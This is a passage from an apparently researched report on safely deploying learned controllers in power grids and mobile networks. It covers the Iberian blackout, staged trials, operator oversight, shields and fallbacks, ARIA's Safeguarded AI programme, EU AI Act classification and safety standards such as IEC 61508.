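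The measures also reduced the load on the lines, which raised the voltage. A long high-voltage line supplies reactive power when lightly loaded and absorbs it when heavily loaded. A controller rewarded for spare line capacity, like several in the competitions, would have received a higher reward for the lighter loading. Power Magazine reports that the operators had also disconnected some shunt reactors while the voltage was low during the oscillations. This is one reason part of the reactor capacity was out of service when the voltage rose.

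T&D World's *The Iberian Outage* reports that one minute before the Iberian blackout, the voltage on the 400 kV grid was below 420 kV, with no notable oscillation. Portugal's upper limit is 420 kV and Spain's is 435 kV, so a check against either limit would have passed. ENTSO-E criticises the Spanish limit as too close to the voltage at which generators disconnect. EPRI adds that fast changes at 400 kV caused overvoltages on the 220 kV side, where protection equipment disconnected the substations that collect power from renewable plants. A model of the 400 kV grid alone would therefore have missed some of the disconnections.

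Conventional power plants were supposed to help control the voltage, but the rules required them to meet a reactive-power target only 75% of the time and didn't specify how quickly they had to respond. Red Eléctrica (2025), the Spanish grid operator, blames plants that failed to provide the dynamic control required of them and says switched reactors can't replace that control. Red Eléctrica is an interested party, and ENTSO-E's panel expressly assigned no liability.

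The final report on the Iberian blackout, as quoted in UKERC's *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout*, concludes that the key problem was ineffective voltage control and that even much higher inertia would not have prevented the loss of synchronism. In *Iberian blackout*, Bialek (2026) traces the direct cause to overlooked interactions between oscillations and voltage stability. Earlier, in June 2025, Dalrymple cited experts who instead suspected fluctuating renewable output and problems with grid synchronisation, and he proposed AI for battery scheduling and frequency stability.

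The findings support faster automatic voltage control, wider margins and models that include voltage as well as line loading. They don't show that a learned controller would have prevented the blackout, and ENTSO-E says existing technology is enough to carry out its recommendations. A learned controller with an incomplete model could have repeated the mistake that people made and that was built into the rules. *The Iberian Blackout* (2025) reproduces the cascade on a standard 39-bus grid with public code, which offers one way to test this.

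### Cascades and shared faults

In a cascade, each failure makes the next one more likely. If every 100 MW of lost generation causes the loss of another 80 MW, an initial loss of 100 MW ends at

100/(1 − 0.8) = 500 MW

If a loss of 100 MW causes the loss of another 100 MW or more, the losses continue until little is left to disconnect. Each of the three large losses in Spain was bigger than the one before. The N-1 criterion doesn't cover such a sequence, because it considers the loss of one element at a time.

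Cascades are faster when many sites react in the same way. Renewable plants in Spain kept a fixed ratio of reactive to active power, so when they reduced their output, they also absorbed less reactive power and the voltage rose. Power Magazine reports that some settings appeared to follow manufacturers' defaults instead of the full range in the grid rules. These were conventional settings, but identical copies of a learned controller would have the same weakness because they would all misjudge a situation at once.

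Engineers call this a common-cause failure. Suppose each of three sites fails during a storm with probability 0.001. If the failures are independent, all three fail with probability 10⁻⁹. If 5% of each site's failures come from a software error that all three share, the probability that all three fail is at least 0.05 × 0.001 = 5 × 10⁻⁵, or 50,000 times as high. Common-cause failures also occur within one site, where a fallback controller that reads the same faulty voltage sensor as the learned controller will fail along with it.

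### Electricity and telecommunications

Power grids and mobile networks also share failures, because each depends on the other. Base stations in Portugal have batteries that last two to eight hours, and critical cells have diesel generators, according to INESC TEC's *The blackout that left millions unreachable across the Iberian Peninsula*. Digital Substation reports that restoring the grid after the Iberian blackout took 12 hours in Portugal and 16 in Spain. By that evening, more than one in three mobile users in Portugal had no service, according to measurements in GSMA's *From Vulnerability to Resilience*.

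The Portuguese regulator ANACOM found that access to the 112 emergency number was severely restricted on fixed networks but still worked wherever at least one mobile network was available, according to the Portuguese news agency Lusa (2025). Spain's digital ministry has since announced that operators will need batteries that maintain mobile coverage for 75% of the population for four hours (*Óscar López anuncia que el Gobierno obligará a mantener la cobertura móvil*, 2026). Restoring the Spanish grid took four times as long.

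A learned controller that saves money by discharging a base station's battery when electricity is expensive might halve a four-hour reserve just before a blackout. Its safety requirements must therefore include a minimum charge, which a shield must enforce even when nothing suggests that the grid will fail.

Grid controllers have the opposite problem, because a blackout can cut the connections they use. In the design that divides a line's spare capacity between two batteries every five minutes, each share needs an expiry time, because an old share can become unsafe when other flows change. A battery that loses contact can keep its last share until it expires, but must then return to a limit that is safe without any messages.

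## Trials, live use and the human operator

A model can have errors that show up only on the real network, so it makes sense for an operator to give a learned controller authority in stages. At each stage, the controller can do more harm than at the previous one, and engineers can learn something they could not have learned earlier.

### From simulator to live use

| Stage | What engineers can learn | What should stop the next stage |
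|---|---|---|
| Simulator | Whether the controller and its shield work if the model is right | Any violation that the guarantee rules out |
| Replay of recorded data | Whether the controller copes with real measurements, including gaps and errors | Inputs outside the range of the proof, or model errors above the assumed bound |
| Running beside the existing controller without effect | Whether data arrive and checks finish on time, and how often the shield would intervene | Missed deadlines, or proposals that nobody can explain |
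| Advice to an operator | Whether people can judge the proposals, and whether accepted actions have the predicted effect | Staff who accept wrong proposals or have no time to check them |
| Limited authority in a few cells or substations | How the controller reacts to the effects of its own actions | A violated limit, an unpredicted effect on neighbours or a failed switch to the fallback |
| Wider closed-loop use | Rare failures, and interactions between many copies | The same findings should return the controller to an earlier stage |

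Replay is weaker evidence than it looks, because the records contain only the consequences of the old controller's actions. Suppose the old and new controllers have an 80% chance of choosing the same action at each five-minute step, independently of the other steps. The chance that they agree for a whole hour is 0.8¹² ≈ 0.07, and for a whole day about 10⁻²⁸. After the first disagreement, engineers need a simulator to work out what would have happened next, so they are testing the controller on the model again.

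Running the controller without carrying out its proposals solves the problem of old data, but it does not show how the grid would respond to those proposals. Suppose the single-bus inverter has a gain of 25 and engineers believe that x, the effect of reactive power on voltage, is 0.05. In their model, each step multiplies the voltage error by 1 − 25x = −0.25, which is stable. If x is really 0.1, the factor is −1.5, and the voltage will swing further with every step once the controller is live. The proposals still look sensible during the trial, because the controller proposes less reactive power whenever the voltage is too high. The engineers can find the mistake before live use only if the existing equipment changes its reactive power enough for them to measure x.

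A small live trial tests the controller's effects but reveals little about rare failures. If 20 cells run for 30 days without a coverage failure, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 3/600, or one failure per 200 cell-days. In a network of 10,000 cells, that rate would allow 50 failures a day. The trial cells' neighbours also keep their old settings. Once the neighbours run the same controller, the cells start reacting to one another, as the two inverters on one bus did. An operator should therefore try the controller on a cluster of adjacent cells before extending it to a whole city.

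### In the control rooms of grid operators

The Swiss transmission operator Swissgrid has moved a tool from advice to closed-loop use. Its Optimizer activates control energy, the power that a grid operator buys at short notice when generation and consumption differ from the plan. According to Steiner's *Artificial intelligence in grid operations*, a company post from February 2026, the tool began with several master's theses. Control room staff were sceptical and hardly used it, partly because it took too much time, so Swissgrid brought in interns to raise the usage rate. Between January and May 2025, the team turned it into an autopilot. The software now predicts how much energy the grid will need, picks the cheapest offers and activates them without approval, while operators keep an overview and regularly check the results.

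This is a real transfer of authority, but the post is weak evidence about safety. Steiner, a communication manager at Swissgrid, mentions no limit on what the software may activate, no fallback and no figures on savings or errors. He also doesn't say whether the software acquired its rule by training. The project's stated goal was a high usage rate, which measures acceptance rather than correctness. Swissgrid may well have better unpublished evidence.

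TenneT, the Dutch transmission operator, keeps people in charge of every action. Its GridOptions tool suggests how to reconfigure substations so that lines do not overload the next day. Viebahn, Kop and colleagues, in *GridOptions Tool*, describe a first version for nine substations in a part of the 110 kV grid with little spare capacity. Operators study the next day's forecasts in the evening, so they can wait about an hour for the result. The software works as follows:

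1. It calculates the line flows for every permitted arrangement of the substations at every time step, both with all elements in service and after single outages. For speed it uses the DC approximation.
2. It discards arrangements that break the security limits and prefers those that stay usable for many hours.
3. It combines arrangements into schedules for the day. High line loading, open busbar couplers (the switches that join two busbars) and switching actions all have a cost, and a shortest-path algorithm finds the cheapest schedule. Different weights for these costs give different schedules.
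4. It groups similar schedules and keeps 20 to 30.
5. The program that TenneT uses in normal operation recalculates these with the full AC equations, again including outages.

An operator then compares the schedules with the default, in which all couplers stay closed, and picks one. The tool may open at most three couplers and can't propose redispatch. If no schedule is good enough, the operators can still use their earlier measures. TenneT itself judges the schedules to be significantly better than those its operators already knew.

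GridOptions is an optimiser, not a trained policy, so it provides no direct evidence about learned controllers. But it covers the N-1 criterion, unlike Malik's shield for learned policies. LF Energy (2026) lists topology optimisation driven by machine learning among TenneT's current measures against congestion.

A computation that takes an hour can be run the evening before, but it is too slow for use during the day. NESO, the British system operator, examined topology tools worldwide and found them too slow for use within the day, particularly when they solve the AC equations, and their interfaces poorly suited to control rooms. NESO nevertheless concludes in *Network Topology Optimisation* that advice from such tools will become an essential part of daily operation. In the United States, the Department of Energy is funding AI tools to support grid operators in real time, according to Larson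 (2026) in *AI Is Usually Cast as a Grid Burden*.

### On trial in mobile networks

Ericsson offers an rApp for antenna tilt, the RET Cell Shaper, which uses reinforcement learning to propose a tilt for each cell, accounting for the effects on neighbouring cells. Ericsson claims an 11% increase in download throughput and a 7% improvement in congestion in one highly congested scenario. The product page doesn't give the baseline for comparison or the length of the test. It describes the whole process as automated, including the tilt change itself, yet marks the product as not closed-loop and not ready for trial. It also doesn't specify who approves each tilt, or whether the product has a fallback or anything like the shield that Ericsson's researchers published in 2021.

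*Towards AI-Native RAN* (2025) reports a large energy-saving trial on China Mobile's commercial 5G network, where the operator already used more than 20 energy-saving techniques. One system predicts traffic from data collected every 15 minutes and adjusts the thresholds of the energy-saving functions. It saved an additional 5.32% of energy compared with methods without AI, and a second system that works at a finer level saved an additional 12.88%. These are the operator's own figures, and they don't measure coverage. The first system only adjusts thresholds in conventional functions, which is a useful way to limit what a learned controller can do. For example, if the threshold may vary only between 10% and 25% load, a bad prediction can't put a cell with 40% load to sleep.

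Vodafone UK and Ericsson tested software that puts 5G radios into a deep sleep when it predicts little traffic. The GSMA's *Ericsson* case study reports energy savings of up to 70% in hours of low traffic, but this is the companies' own best-case figure. The radios are designed to reactivate quickly, but an operator would need to know how quickly, since an emergency call may have to wait that long.

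### ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme

None of these accounts includes a mathematical guarantee. ARIA, the British agency that funded Dalrymple's work on proofs, wanted an operator in a safety-critical field to be using an AI system with a quantitative guarantee by 2028. It set this ambitious goal in its call for proposals, *Safeguarded AI* (2024).

The scheme has three parts. A world model describes how the system behaves, including what is uncertain. A specification states which behaviour is acceptable. The third part is a proof certificate, which ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page on its funded teams defines as an efficiently checkable argument that a controller satisfies the specification in that world model. A "gatekeeper" built from these parts checks what other AI systems propose.

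Ammann, in *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's revised thesis of May 2026, gives an example of a specification, a bound on the probability of harm relative to doing nothing. One way to write it is

P(harm with the controller) ≤ P(harm without action) + ε

This requirement can be weak for a power grid. An overloaded grid might collapse with probability 0.3 without any action. If ε is 0.001, a controller that lets it collapse with probability 0.301 complies, even if the operators' usual measures would have cut the risk to 0.01. Comparing the controller with present operation would be stricter.

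Certificates are attractive because checking one takes far less work than finding it. An expert may need months to find a Lyapunov function for voltage control in a large grid, but a checker only has to confirm that the function's value falls in every step. Ammann suggests training neural networks to find such functions and using a small, trusted program to check them. That check still has to cover every state, which is what made neural network verification slow. For closed-loop systems, the thesis proposes certifying a main controller, a run-time monitor and a backup controller together, which is the Simplex architecture with a proof covering the whole system.

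ARIA's call listed several applications in energy and telecommunications, including balancing supply and demand in real time, keeping network models up to date, and allocating a transmitter's beams to reduce its energy use. The first phase had £5.4 million for about ten teams, who were to build test problems and collect requirements from users. The University of Oxford puts the number of teams at nine in *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025).

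One of them, SAGEflex, works on coordinating electric vehicles, heat pumps and batteries with multi-agent reinforcement learning, in which many learned controllers act on the same system. The team says the lack of safety guarantees has kept grid operators from adopting this method. PSAL Oxford's *ARIA SAGEflex* lists two results from 2026. The first is a method for coordinating large numbers of devices within the network's limits. The second uses reinforcement learning to adjust the power of processors in AI data centres to help stabilise the grid's frequency.

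Another project aims to save energy in radio access networks. Net AI, a company from the University of Edinburgh, used ARIA's support to build synthetic network data and test environments, so that operators can evaluate energy-saving decisions before applying them to a live network. According to company figures reported by the university's Bayes Centre, where Net AI is based, its software typically cuts the energy use of radio networks by 10 to 35%, and by up to 60% at some antennas. The company deliberately biases its traffic forecast upwards, because underestimating demand would harm the service.

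In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot*, published on 28 November 2025, Dalrymple explained that he had stopped the programme's work on machine learning for the gatekeeper because general AI models had improved faster than he had expected. He thought many of the necessary abilities would soon appear without ARIA's money. The £18 million set aside for this work went to the tools for models and proofs. ARIA later dropped the second phase of applications, which would have funded a few teams to build a deployable product for a physical system. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* programme page, the first-phase projects will run to their planned end, and a few may receive extensions. The main application is now cybersecurity, with £22 million for eight projects. Dalrymple has become an adviser, and Nora Ammann directs the programme.

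Energy and telecommunications remain on the list of possible applications, and Ammann leaves open whether there will be another call in 2027, the year the programme ends. But without the second phase, the programme itself is now much less likely to put a certified grid or radio controller into operation. Better AI models may make proofs easier to find, but researchers will still need measurements from a real grid and an operator willing to run a trial.

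### The operator as a safeguard

Until controllers come with certificates, operators rely partly on people to catch bad proposals. There is little direct evidence on how well this works in a control room.

Viebahn, Ayedh and colleagues (2025), in *User Experience Evaluation of an AI-Based Decision-Support Tool*, studied all eight senior operators who use GridOptions at TenneT. The study was part of AI4REALNET, an EU-funded research project, and several of the researchers work for TenneT or did at the time. Each operator went through 11 small tasks in the control room, and none failed a task. Four made no mistakes and needed no help, two asked a question about the substation drawings, and two needed help more often.

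| Measure | Score out of 100 | Operators |
|---|---|---|
| Success in the tasks | 90 | 8 |
| Trust in AI tools | 69.2 | 8 |
| Usability | 91.7 | 3 |
| Workload (lower is better) | 0.0 | 3 |

The last two scores come from only three people, two of whom the researchers had chosen because they did so well in the tasks. More importantly, the tests contained no bad proposals, so they show that operators can use the tool but not that operators would notice if it were wrong. Viebahn and colleagues list this as a topic for further tests and add that the results might differ under stress.

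GridOptions shows operators several options with evidence for and against each, instead of one recommendation to accept or reject. Its designers expect this to reduce over-reliance. However, operators sometimes skipped the drawing with the exact switching actions because they already knew what it would show, which suggests that the risk remains. Skipping it saves time on normal days, but the drawing is also where an operator would notice an unusual action.

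To measure over-reliance, an operator could mix deliberately wrong proposals into the real ones and use software to prevent anyone from executing them. Suppose one real proposal in 500 is dangerous and staff review ten a day. They would then see a dangerous one every 50 days on average. If they catch 90% of these, one gets through every 500 days, and if they catch half, one gets through every 100 days. A test with 20 wrong proposals would usually distinguish these two catch rates, but it would not measure the rate precisely. If staff caught 18, the true rate could be anywhere from 68% to 99%.

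Researchers have built suitable experiments for other control rooms. *Analyzing Operator States and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support* (2024) uses a simulated formaldehyde plant. One group of participants works with ordinary on-screen procedures, while another also sees an AI system's suggestions, including the cause of a predicted failure before the alarm goes off. Adding some wrong suggestions to this set-up would show how often people follow bad advice they would not have thought of themselves.

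Checking a proposal also takes time. NESO notes that working out the best switching actions by hand becomes harder when an operator combines two or three of them. Checking a combination proposed by software also becomes harder, so the operator needs a separate power-flow study. If that study uses the same grid model as the software, it will not reveal errors in the model.

Alarms also take up operators' attention. The model monitor described earlier produced more than three false alarms a day. If the model fails once in 100 days, only about one alarm in 300 is genuine, and staff may miss it among the false ones. Raising the alarm threshold reduces false alarms but also makes the monitor miss some real failures.

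Automation can also take away the practice that operators need for when it fails. If a control room has 30 operators, and once a year the software stops and one of them has to do its work by hand for a shift, each operator would do this on average once in 30 years. Regular shifts without the software would maintain the skill, but control would be slightly worse during those shifts. Swissgrid's staff had activated control energy themselves for decades before they had the autopilot, but people who join later may never have done so.

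*A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures*, which the GridOptions study uses, calls the tool's way of working "assistance" because people make and carry out every decision. *Advancing Power Grid Decision-Making*, from TU Delft, argues that one-way advice is not enough and that operators and software should exchange feedback and learn from each other. This exchange might help operators understand the software's proposals, but software that learns from its users changes while in use, so earlier tests may no longer apply.

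### Oversight at different time scales

How much a person can do depends mainly on the time between a proposal and its execution.

| Time available | Example | What people can do |
|---|---|---|
| Hours | Substation schedules for the next day, daily tilt changes | Approve each action |
| Minutes | Switching and redispatch during the day | Approve single actions if the review is short |
| Seconds or less | Slice allocations, battery power | Set limits, audit the records and withdraw authority |
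| Milliseconds | Inverters, scheduling in a base station | Approve the controller and its limits before installation |

Human review is difficult when decisions are only minutes apart. If a grid controller proposes an action every five minutes, and the power-flow study and the phone call to a substation take four, the operator has one minute to think. Some designers would instead let the action go ahead unless the operator vetoes it. But an operator busy with an alarm will not object, and the software can't distinguish this from consent. A system with a veto therefore needs the same shield as one in closed loop.

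At shorter time scales, people have to decide in advance what the controller may do. *Intelligence as a Founding Principle* (2026) describes this for an Open RAN antenna array that saves energy by switching off some elements. An rApp calculates how far the array can shrink while meeting the service requirements. The RIC passes this limit down as a policy, and an xApp picks a configuration within it from current measurements. The operator then reviews energy use and service quality and decides whether the model needs an update. In *From RAN Control to Agentic Intelligence* (2026), a language-model agent deploys the rApps, and the limits come partly from contracts in which customers accept a bounded loss of quality when the operator wants to save energy.

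Such a limit must keep the network safe for as long as a person may need to react. A slice controller that makes a decision every 250 milliseconds will make 2,400 decisions in the ten minutes it might take someone to notice a fault. If an emergency slice can receive up to 12 Mbit/s of traffic and each block carries 0.5 Mbit/s, the operator should set the slice's minimum at 24 blocks. With a minimum of 20, the queue could grow by 2 Mbit every second until someone intervened.

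Auditing has to be selective too. The same controller makes 345,600 decisions a day, and a person who reviews 100 of them at random has about a 1% chance of finding a fault that affects one decision in 10,000. It is better to review the cases where the shield intervened, the fallback took over or a prediction was wrong. A small random sample is still useful because it can reveal faults that these triggers miss.

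Someone must have the right to withdraw the controller's authority without asking first, including at night, and the fallback must be ready. Software can withdraw authority faster than a person, as the decision module in the Simplex architecture does. The operator also has to know where the controller is running. *Intelligence as a Founding Principle* says that when the model, the computer and the radio equipment come from different suppliers, the operator must verify which version of the model each node uses after an update or a rollback. If an operator withdraws a faulty version from 1,000 base stations and the command fails at 2% of them, 20 stations will keep running it.

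## Laws, reliability rules and safety standards

An operator who gives a controller authority in stages still decides alone whether the evidence is good enough. Laws, reliability rules and technical standards allow outsiders to question that decision. Most regulate how a company develops, documents and supervises a system, and few limit how often it may fail. A shield or a proof therefore covers only part of what an assessor checks.

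### The EU's high-risk category

Apart from outright bans, the strictest rules in the EU's 2024 AI Act apply to AI systems it classifies as high-risk. According to Bayern Innovativ's *EU Postpones AI Regulations for Critical Infrastructure*, the infrastructure category in Annex III covers safety components in the operation of critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, and the supply of water, gas, heat or electricity. Critical digital infrastructure includes public mobile networks. A grid or radio controller can therefore be high-risk, but only if it is a safety component.

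The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, rewrote the definition of a safety component and postponed the duties for high-risk systems. These duties now apply from 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems, which include grid and network controllers, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by EU product law, such as lifts.

A component now qualifies as a safety component if its intended purpose is to prevent or mitigate risks to the health and safety of persons or property, or if its failure would endanger them. Article 6(1a) excludes systems that serve only non-safety aspects of purposes such as performance optimisation or automation, but Article 6(1b) still includes any system whose failure would endanger health and safety. According to a recital, the provider determines the intended purpose, but Article 6(1b) applies regardless, so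 a provider can't avoid the duties just by calling its controller an optimiser.

Mondaq's *AI Regulatory Update for Energy*, a legal commentary from May 2026, says that Annex III covers most operational AI in energy management. This is hard to reconcile with the definition adopted in July, which makes coverage depend on what happens when the system fails.

### Three systems under the definition

A voltage controller is the clearest case. If its gain is too high, voltage errors grow, which can destroy equipment and trip generators. It is therefore probably a safety component even if its supplier sells it as a way to reduce losses. The supplier could reasonably object that Recital 55 of the original Act describes safety components of infrastructure as systems that protect it but aren't needed for it to function, and a grid can't function without voltage control. But a recital only helps to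 interpret the articles, and Article 6(1b) contains no such exception.

The exclusion for performance optimisation is the starting point for classifying an antenna-tilt optimiser. Under Article 6(1c), a product also doesn't count as high-risk merely because it needs an outside assessment for radio interference. Article 6(1b) may still apply if a bad tilt could leave a street without any network for an emergency call. If the optimiser can only choose among tilts that keep the street covered, or if other operators' networks reliably cover it, the supplier has a good case that the optimiser is not high-risk.

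An advisory tool such as TenneT's GridOptions does not directly endanger anyone, because an operator picks the schedule and a second program recalculates it. Article 6(3) of the Act also exempts some Annex III systems that pose no significant risk, for instance because they only prepare a person's assessment. A provider that uses this exemption must document its reasoning and register the system. The argument that the tool is only advisory is weaker if operators accept whatever it ranks first. GridOptions has no trained policy, but the Act may still cover it, since the Omnibus's codes for assessment bodies include AI systems based on search and optimisation.

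If a shield makes every failure of the learned policy harmless, the supplier can argue that the policy is no longer a safety component. The shield then clearly is one, because its purpose is to prevent harm. But if the shield is a hand-written table of permitted actions, it may not count as an AI system, and the high-risk duties might then cover neither the policy nor the shield.

### What the duties require

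The Digital Omnibus on AI did not amend the four articles of the AI Act that matter most here. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) prints the Act with all changes marked.

| Duty | What the Act requires | What the technical methods can supply |
|---|---|---|
| Risk management (Article 9) | Identify and reduce foreseeable risks throughout the system's life; test against metrics and probabilistic thresholds set in advance | A formal safety requirement and a safe set, but no answer to how much risk is acceptable |
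| Logging (Article 12) | Record relevant events automatically | Records of proposals, shield interventions and switches to the fallback |
| Human oversight (Article 14) | Enable people to understand the system, override it and stop it in a safe state | A fallback verified for the state in which somebody stops the controller |
| Accuracy and robustness (Article 15) | Reach and declare an appropriate accuracy; withstand errors and faults, for example with a backup | Verified output bounds and margins for known errors |

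None of these articles specifies a failure rate. The provider chooses the threshold and, for infrastructure systems, checks its own compliance without an outside assessment body. A controller with a safety proof and one that has only passed its supplier's tests could both comply.

The Act requires companies to keep logs for at least six months, which is demanding for fast controllers. A slice controller that acts every 250 milliseconds makes about 63 million decisions in that time. To be useful after an accident, each log entry would need to include the measurements, the proposed action, the executed action and the policy version.

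The oversight duty fits the Simplex architecture well, because a safe stop requires a fallback.

The Act also requires providers to report a "serious and irreversible disruption" of critical infrastructure within two days of becoming aware of it. A blackout that ends after 16 hours is serious, but it may not count as irreversible.

Controllers in service before 2 December 2027 are exempt from the high-risk duties until their design changes significantly, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. The exemption also covers later units of the same type and model, so a supplier could install a controller in one substation in November 2027 and in a thousand more afterwards. The Omnibus does not specify whether retraining counts as a significant design change. In technical terms, retraining matters less for a shielded policy than for one that relies on neural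 network verification.

Article 60 permits live tests before a system goes on the market. The tests may last six months and be extended once by another six, and it must be possible to reverse or disregard the system's decisions. An engineer can reverse a change in antenna tilt but cannot undo an emergency call that failed because of it. The time limit also restricts what a trial can show. If twenty cells run for the full year without a coverage failure, the upper bound on the failure rate is 3/7,300, or one failure in about 2,400 cell-days. In a network of 10,000 cells, that bound would allow about four failures a day.

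### Reliability rules in North America

The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes reliability standards for the transmission grid, which have been enforceable in the United States since the Energy Policy Act of 2005, according to POWER Magazine's *FERC Orders Mandatory NERC Reliability Standards*. They mostly specify what a utility must achieve, whatever software it uses. For example, TOP-001 requires an assessment of the grid's present and potential condition at least every 30 minutes, PER-003 requires certified staff in control rooms, and CIP-010 requires utilities to track changes to the software of critical control systems.

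A utility that uses a learned controller remains responsible for meeting these standards. The 30-minute assessment would be a weak check on such a controller. A controller that acts every five minutes, for example, could take six actions between assessments. A shield that tests N-1 security before every action would do more than the rule requires.

NERC has said more about the benefits of AI as a tool for operators than about requirements for it. Its *Comments of the North American Electric Reliability Corporation*, submitted to the US Department of Energy, concentrates on how AI could support reliability. NERC's binding work on AI in 2026 concerns data centres as consumers of electricity. In May, NERC published a guideline on large loads, which Morgan Lewis' *NERC Reliability Guideline Signals Expanded Focus on Reliability Effects* (2026) describes as voluntary. *NERC, PJM Advance Computational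 Load Reliability Requirements* (Patel, 2026) reports that the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) ordered NERC in July to file mandatory standards by the end of the year, and that NERC submitted a proposal in November.

These rules don't regulate learned controllers, but the problem that prompted them affects every shield. NERC has observed large loads dropping or oscillating within seconds, which leaves operators little or no time to respond. A shield may underestimate the largest possible disturbance if it relies on records from before these data centres existed.

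On 17 September 2026, New York's Public Service Commission gave electricity, gas and water utilities 60 days to file an inventory of all their AI uses, together with their policies and procedures, according to Utility Dive's *AI in the Power Sector*. The order opens an inquiry, although the article's headline calls it an audit. The commission will compare the procedures with commonly accepted frameworks for AI governance. It defines AI as systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives set by people, which covers both advisory tools and closed-loop controllers. The inventories would at least show where utilities are running learned controllers. The uses that Utility Dive mentions, such as predicting outages and inspecting equipment, don't include closed-loop control of the grid.

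### Guidance from security agencies and Ofgem

Nine agencies from seven countries, including the US cybersecurity agency CISA, published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025). Operational technology means the computers that control physical equipment. The guidance names two risks that correspond closely to failed assumptions in a shield's theorem. First, the model of a process can drift away from the process over time, so that the real system makes transitions the model doesn't allow. Second, AI can bypass a safety process, so that an action the shield hasn't allowed reaches the equipment.

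Security agencies can also ask who is able to change the shield, its sensors or the line that carries commands to the equipment. Most of the technical papers leave this question out. If the shield and the policy run on one server with one administrator password, an attacker who gains access to the policy can also disable the shield.

Ofgem, the energy regulator in Great Britain, updated its guidance *Ethical AI use in the energy sector* (2026) in May 2026. The guidance says that AI has moved from early pilots to increasing operational use within a year. The new version adds a section on explainable AI in grid management and clarifies the text on black boxes (models whose reasoning people can't inspect). Ofgem's *AI Reg Lab High level findings for licensees and stakeholders* (2026) favours decisions that are "human-led, AI-assisted".

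That phrase suits day-ahead switching schedules but not an inverter that reacts in milliseconds. An explanation also doesn't guarantee safety. An action can be understandable and still overload a line, while a shield can block an overload even if nobody understands the policy. Ofgem is still working out what evidence to expect and has asked companies for their views on AI assurance. Frontier Economics' *Response to Ofgem's Call for Input on AI Assurance* (2026) includes a section on what firms could have to show.

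### Telecom rules: continuity and emergency calls

Telecom law mostly regulates the service, whether a person, a fixed rule or a neural network controls it. Under Article 108 of the European Electronic Communications Code, voice service providers must take all necessary measures to ensure uninterrupted access to emergency services. The EU's NIS2 directive on cybersecurity requires operators to manage risks to their networks and to send a first warning within 24 hours of becoming aware of a significant incident.

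These duties apply whether or not a controller counts as a safety component. If a tilt optimiser cuts off emergency calls, the operator can't defend itself by saying the software was only meant to improve data rates. But the duties don't prescribe any particular proof or test before a controller goes live. Regulators usually learn of a problem from an outage, and a small coverage hole may never show up in an outage report. An operator can turn the duties into precise requirements for a shield, such as a minimum number of resource blocks for emergency calls and a ban on tilts that leave an inhabited place uncovered.

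### Safety integrity levels

Technical standards come closer to setting a numerical limit. IEC 61508 is the general international standard for functional safety, which covers electronic systems that must work correctly to prevent harm. It assigns each safety function a safety integrity level (SIL) from 1 to 4. For functions in frequent or continuous use, each level allows a range of dangerous failures per hour. The last column applies the rule of three to the upper end of that range.

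| Level | Dangerous failures per hour | Failure-free operation needed to show the upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 34 years |
| SIL 2 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 340 years |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 3,400 years |
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ | 34,000 years |

Nobody can test a controller for that long, and IEC 61508 doesn't require it. Engineers calculate failure rates for hardware, which wears out at random. A software fault is present from the start and causes a failure whenever an input triggers it, so for software the standard prescribes development methods that become stricter with each level. Many of these methods rely on engineers tracing each requirement to code that a reviewer can read. Engineers can do this for a shield, but not for a neural network, because its weights contain no line of code that corresponds to a requirement.

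The 2010 edition of IEC 61508 hardly mentions AI. It lists AI as a technique for correcting faults and recommends against using it from SIL 2 upwards. The standard gives assessors no method for approving a learned controller as a safety function, though it does not ban learned controllers in general.

ISO/IEC TR 5469, a 2024 technical report, addresses this gap. It contains no binding requirements, but it sorts AI technology into three classes. Existing safety standards are sufficient for Class I. Class II needs additional methods, which engineers can identify. For Class III, no adequate methods are known. The report also distinguishes AI inside a safety function from AI that conventional safety functions supervise. A learned policy behind a shield belongs to the second group if the shield is conventional software, and an assessor can then concentrate on the shield.

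The policy still matters, because the report recognises that AI outside a safety function can increase the demands on it. Suppose a policy proposes one dangerous action a day, and the shield wrongly permits one in 1,000 of them because of a sensor fault or a software error. The rate of dangerous failures is then

0.001/24 ≈ 4 × 10⁻⁵ per hour

which misses even SIL 1. With one dangerous proposal a month, the rate would be about 1.4 × 10⁻⁶, within the range for SIL 1. The theorem allows any policy because it assumes a perfect shield. Once the shield can fail, a better policy makes the whole system safer.

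### A safety case for a shielded controller

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular place. It suits learned controllers because it can combine a proof with tests, measurements and operating rules, and must include the assumptions behind each.

For the base station with the battery and the slow diesel generator, for example, the overall claim is that the learned controller's decisions never cause the station to lose power during a grid outage.

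| Claim | Argument | Evidence | Assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every permitted action keeps the station in the safe set | Backward computation and induction | A second program recomputes the set | At most one unit drains per step; the generator starts within two steps |
| The shield knows the battery level | It subtracts the largest sensor error from each reading | Calibration records and comparison with a second meter | The error never exceeds one unit |
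| Only permitted actions reach the generator | No other program can send it commands | Tests of every table entry, timing measurements and a security review | Nobody changes the software or wiring unnoticed |
| The station detects a wrong model in time | A monitor starts the generator if the battery drains too fast | Tests with deliberately added faults | Enough charge remains when the monitor reacts |

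The table doesn't include the policy's average reward or its training. An assessor would probably spend the most time on the last column and ask, for example, how often the generator fails to start. If it fails once in 100 attempts and the site has four long outages a year, the station loses power about once in 25 years, however good the shield is. The overall claim remains true, since the controller didn't cause those failures. But an emergency caller needs a working base station, so the operator would also need a claim about the whole site.

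A long safety case can still be wrong. After a British Nimrod aircraft caught fire and crashed in 2006, killing 14 people, Charles Haddon-Cave's official review found that its safety case had missed serious dangers, partly because the people who wrote it assumed the aircraft was safe anyway. People could make the same assumption about a learned controller because a theorem supports its shield. The assessor should therefore be independent of the supplier and look for situations where the theorem's assumptions fail, and the operator should reopen the safety case whenever a monitor detects one.

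### SAFERai.power

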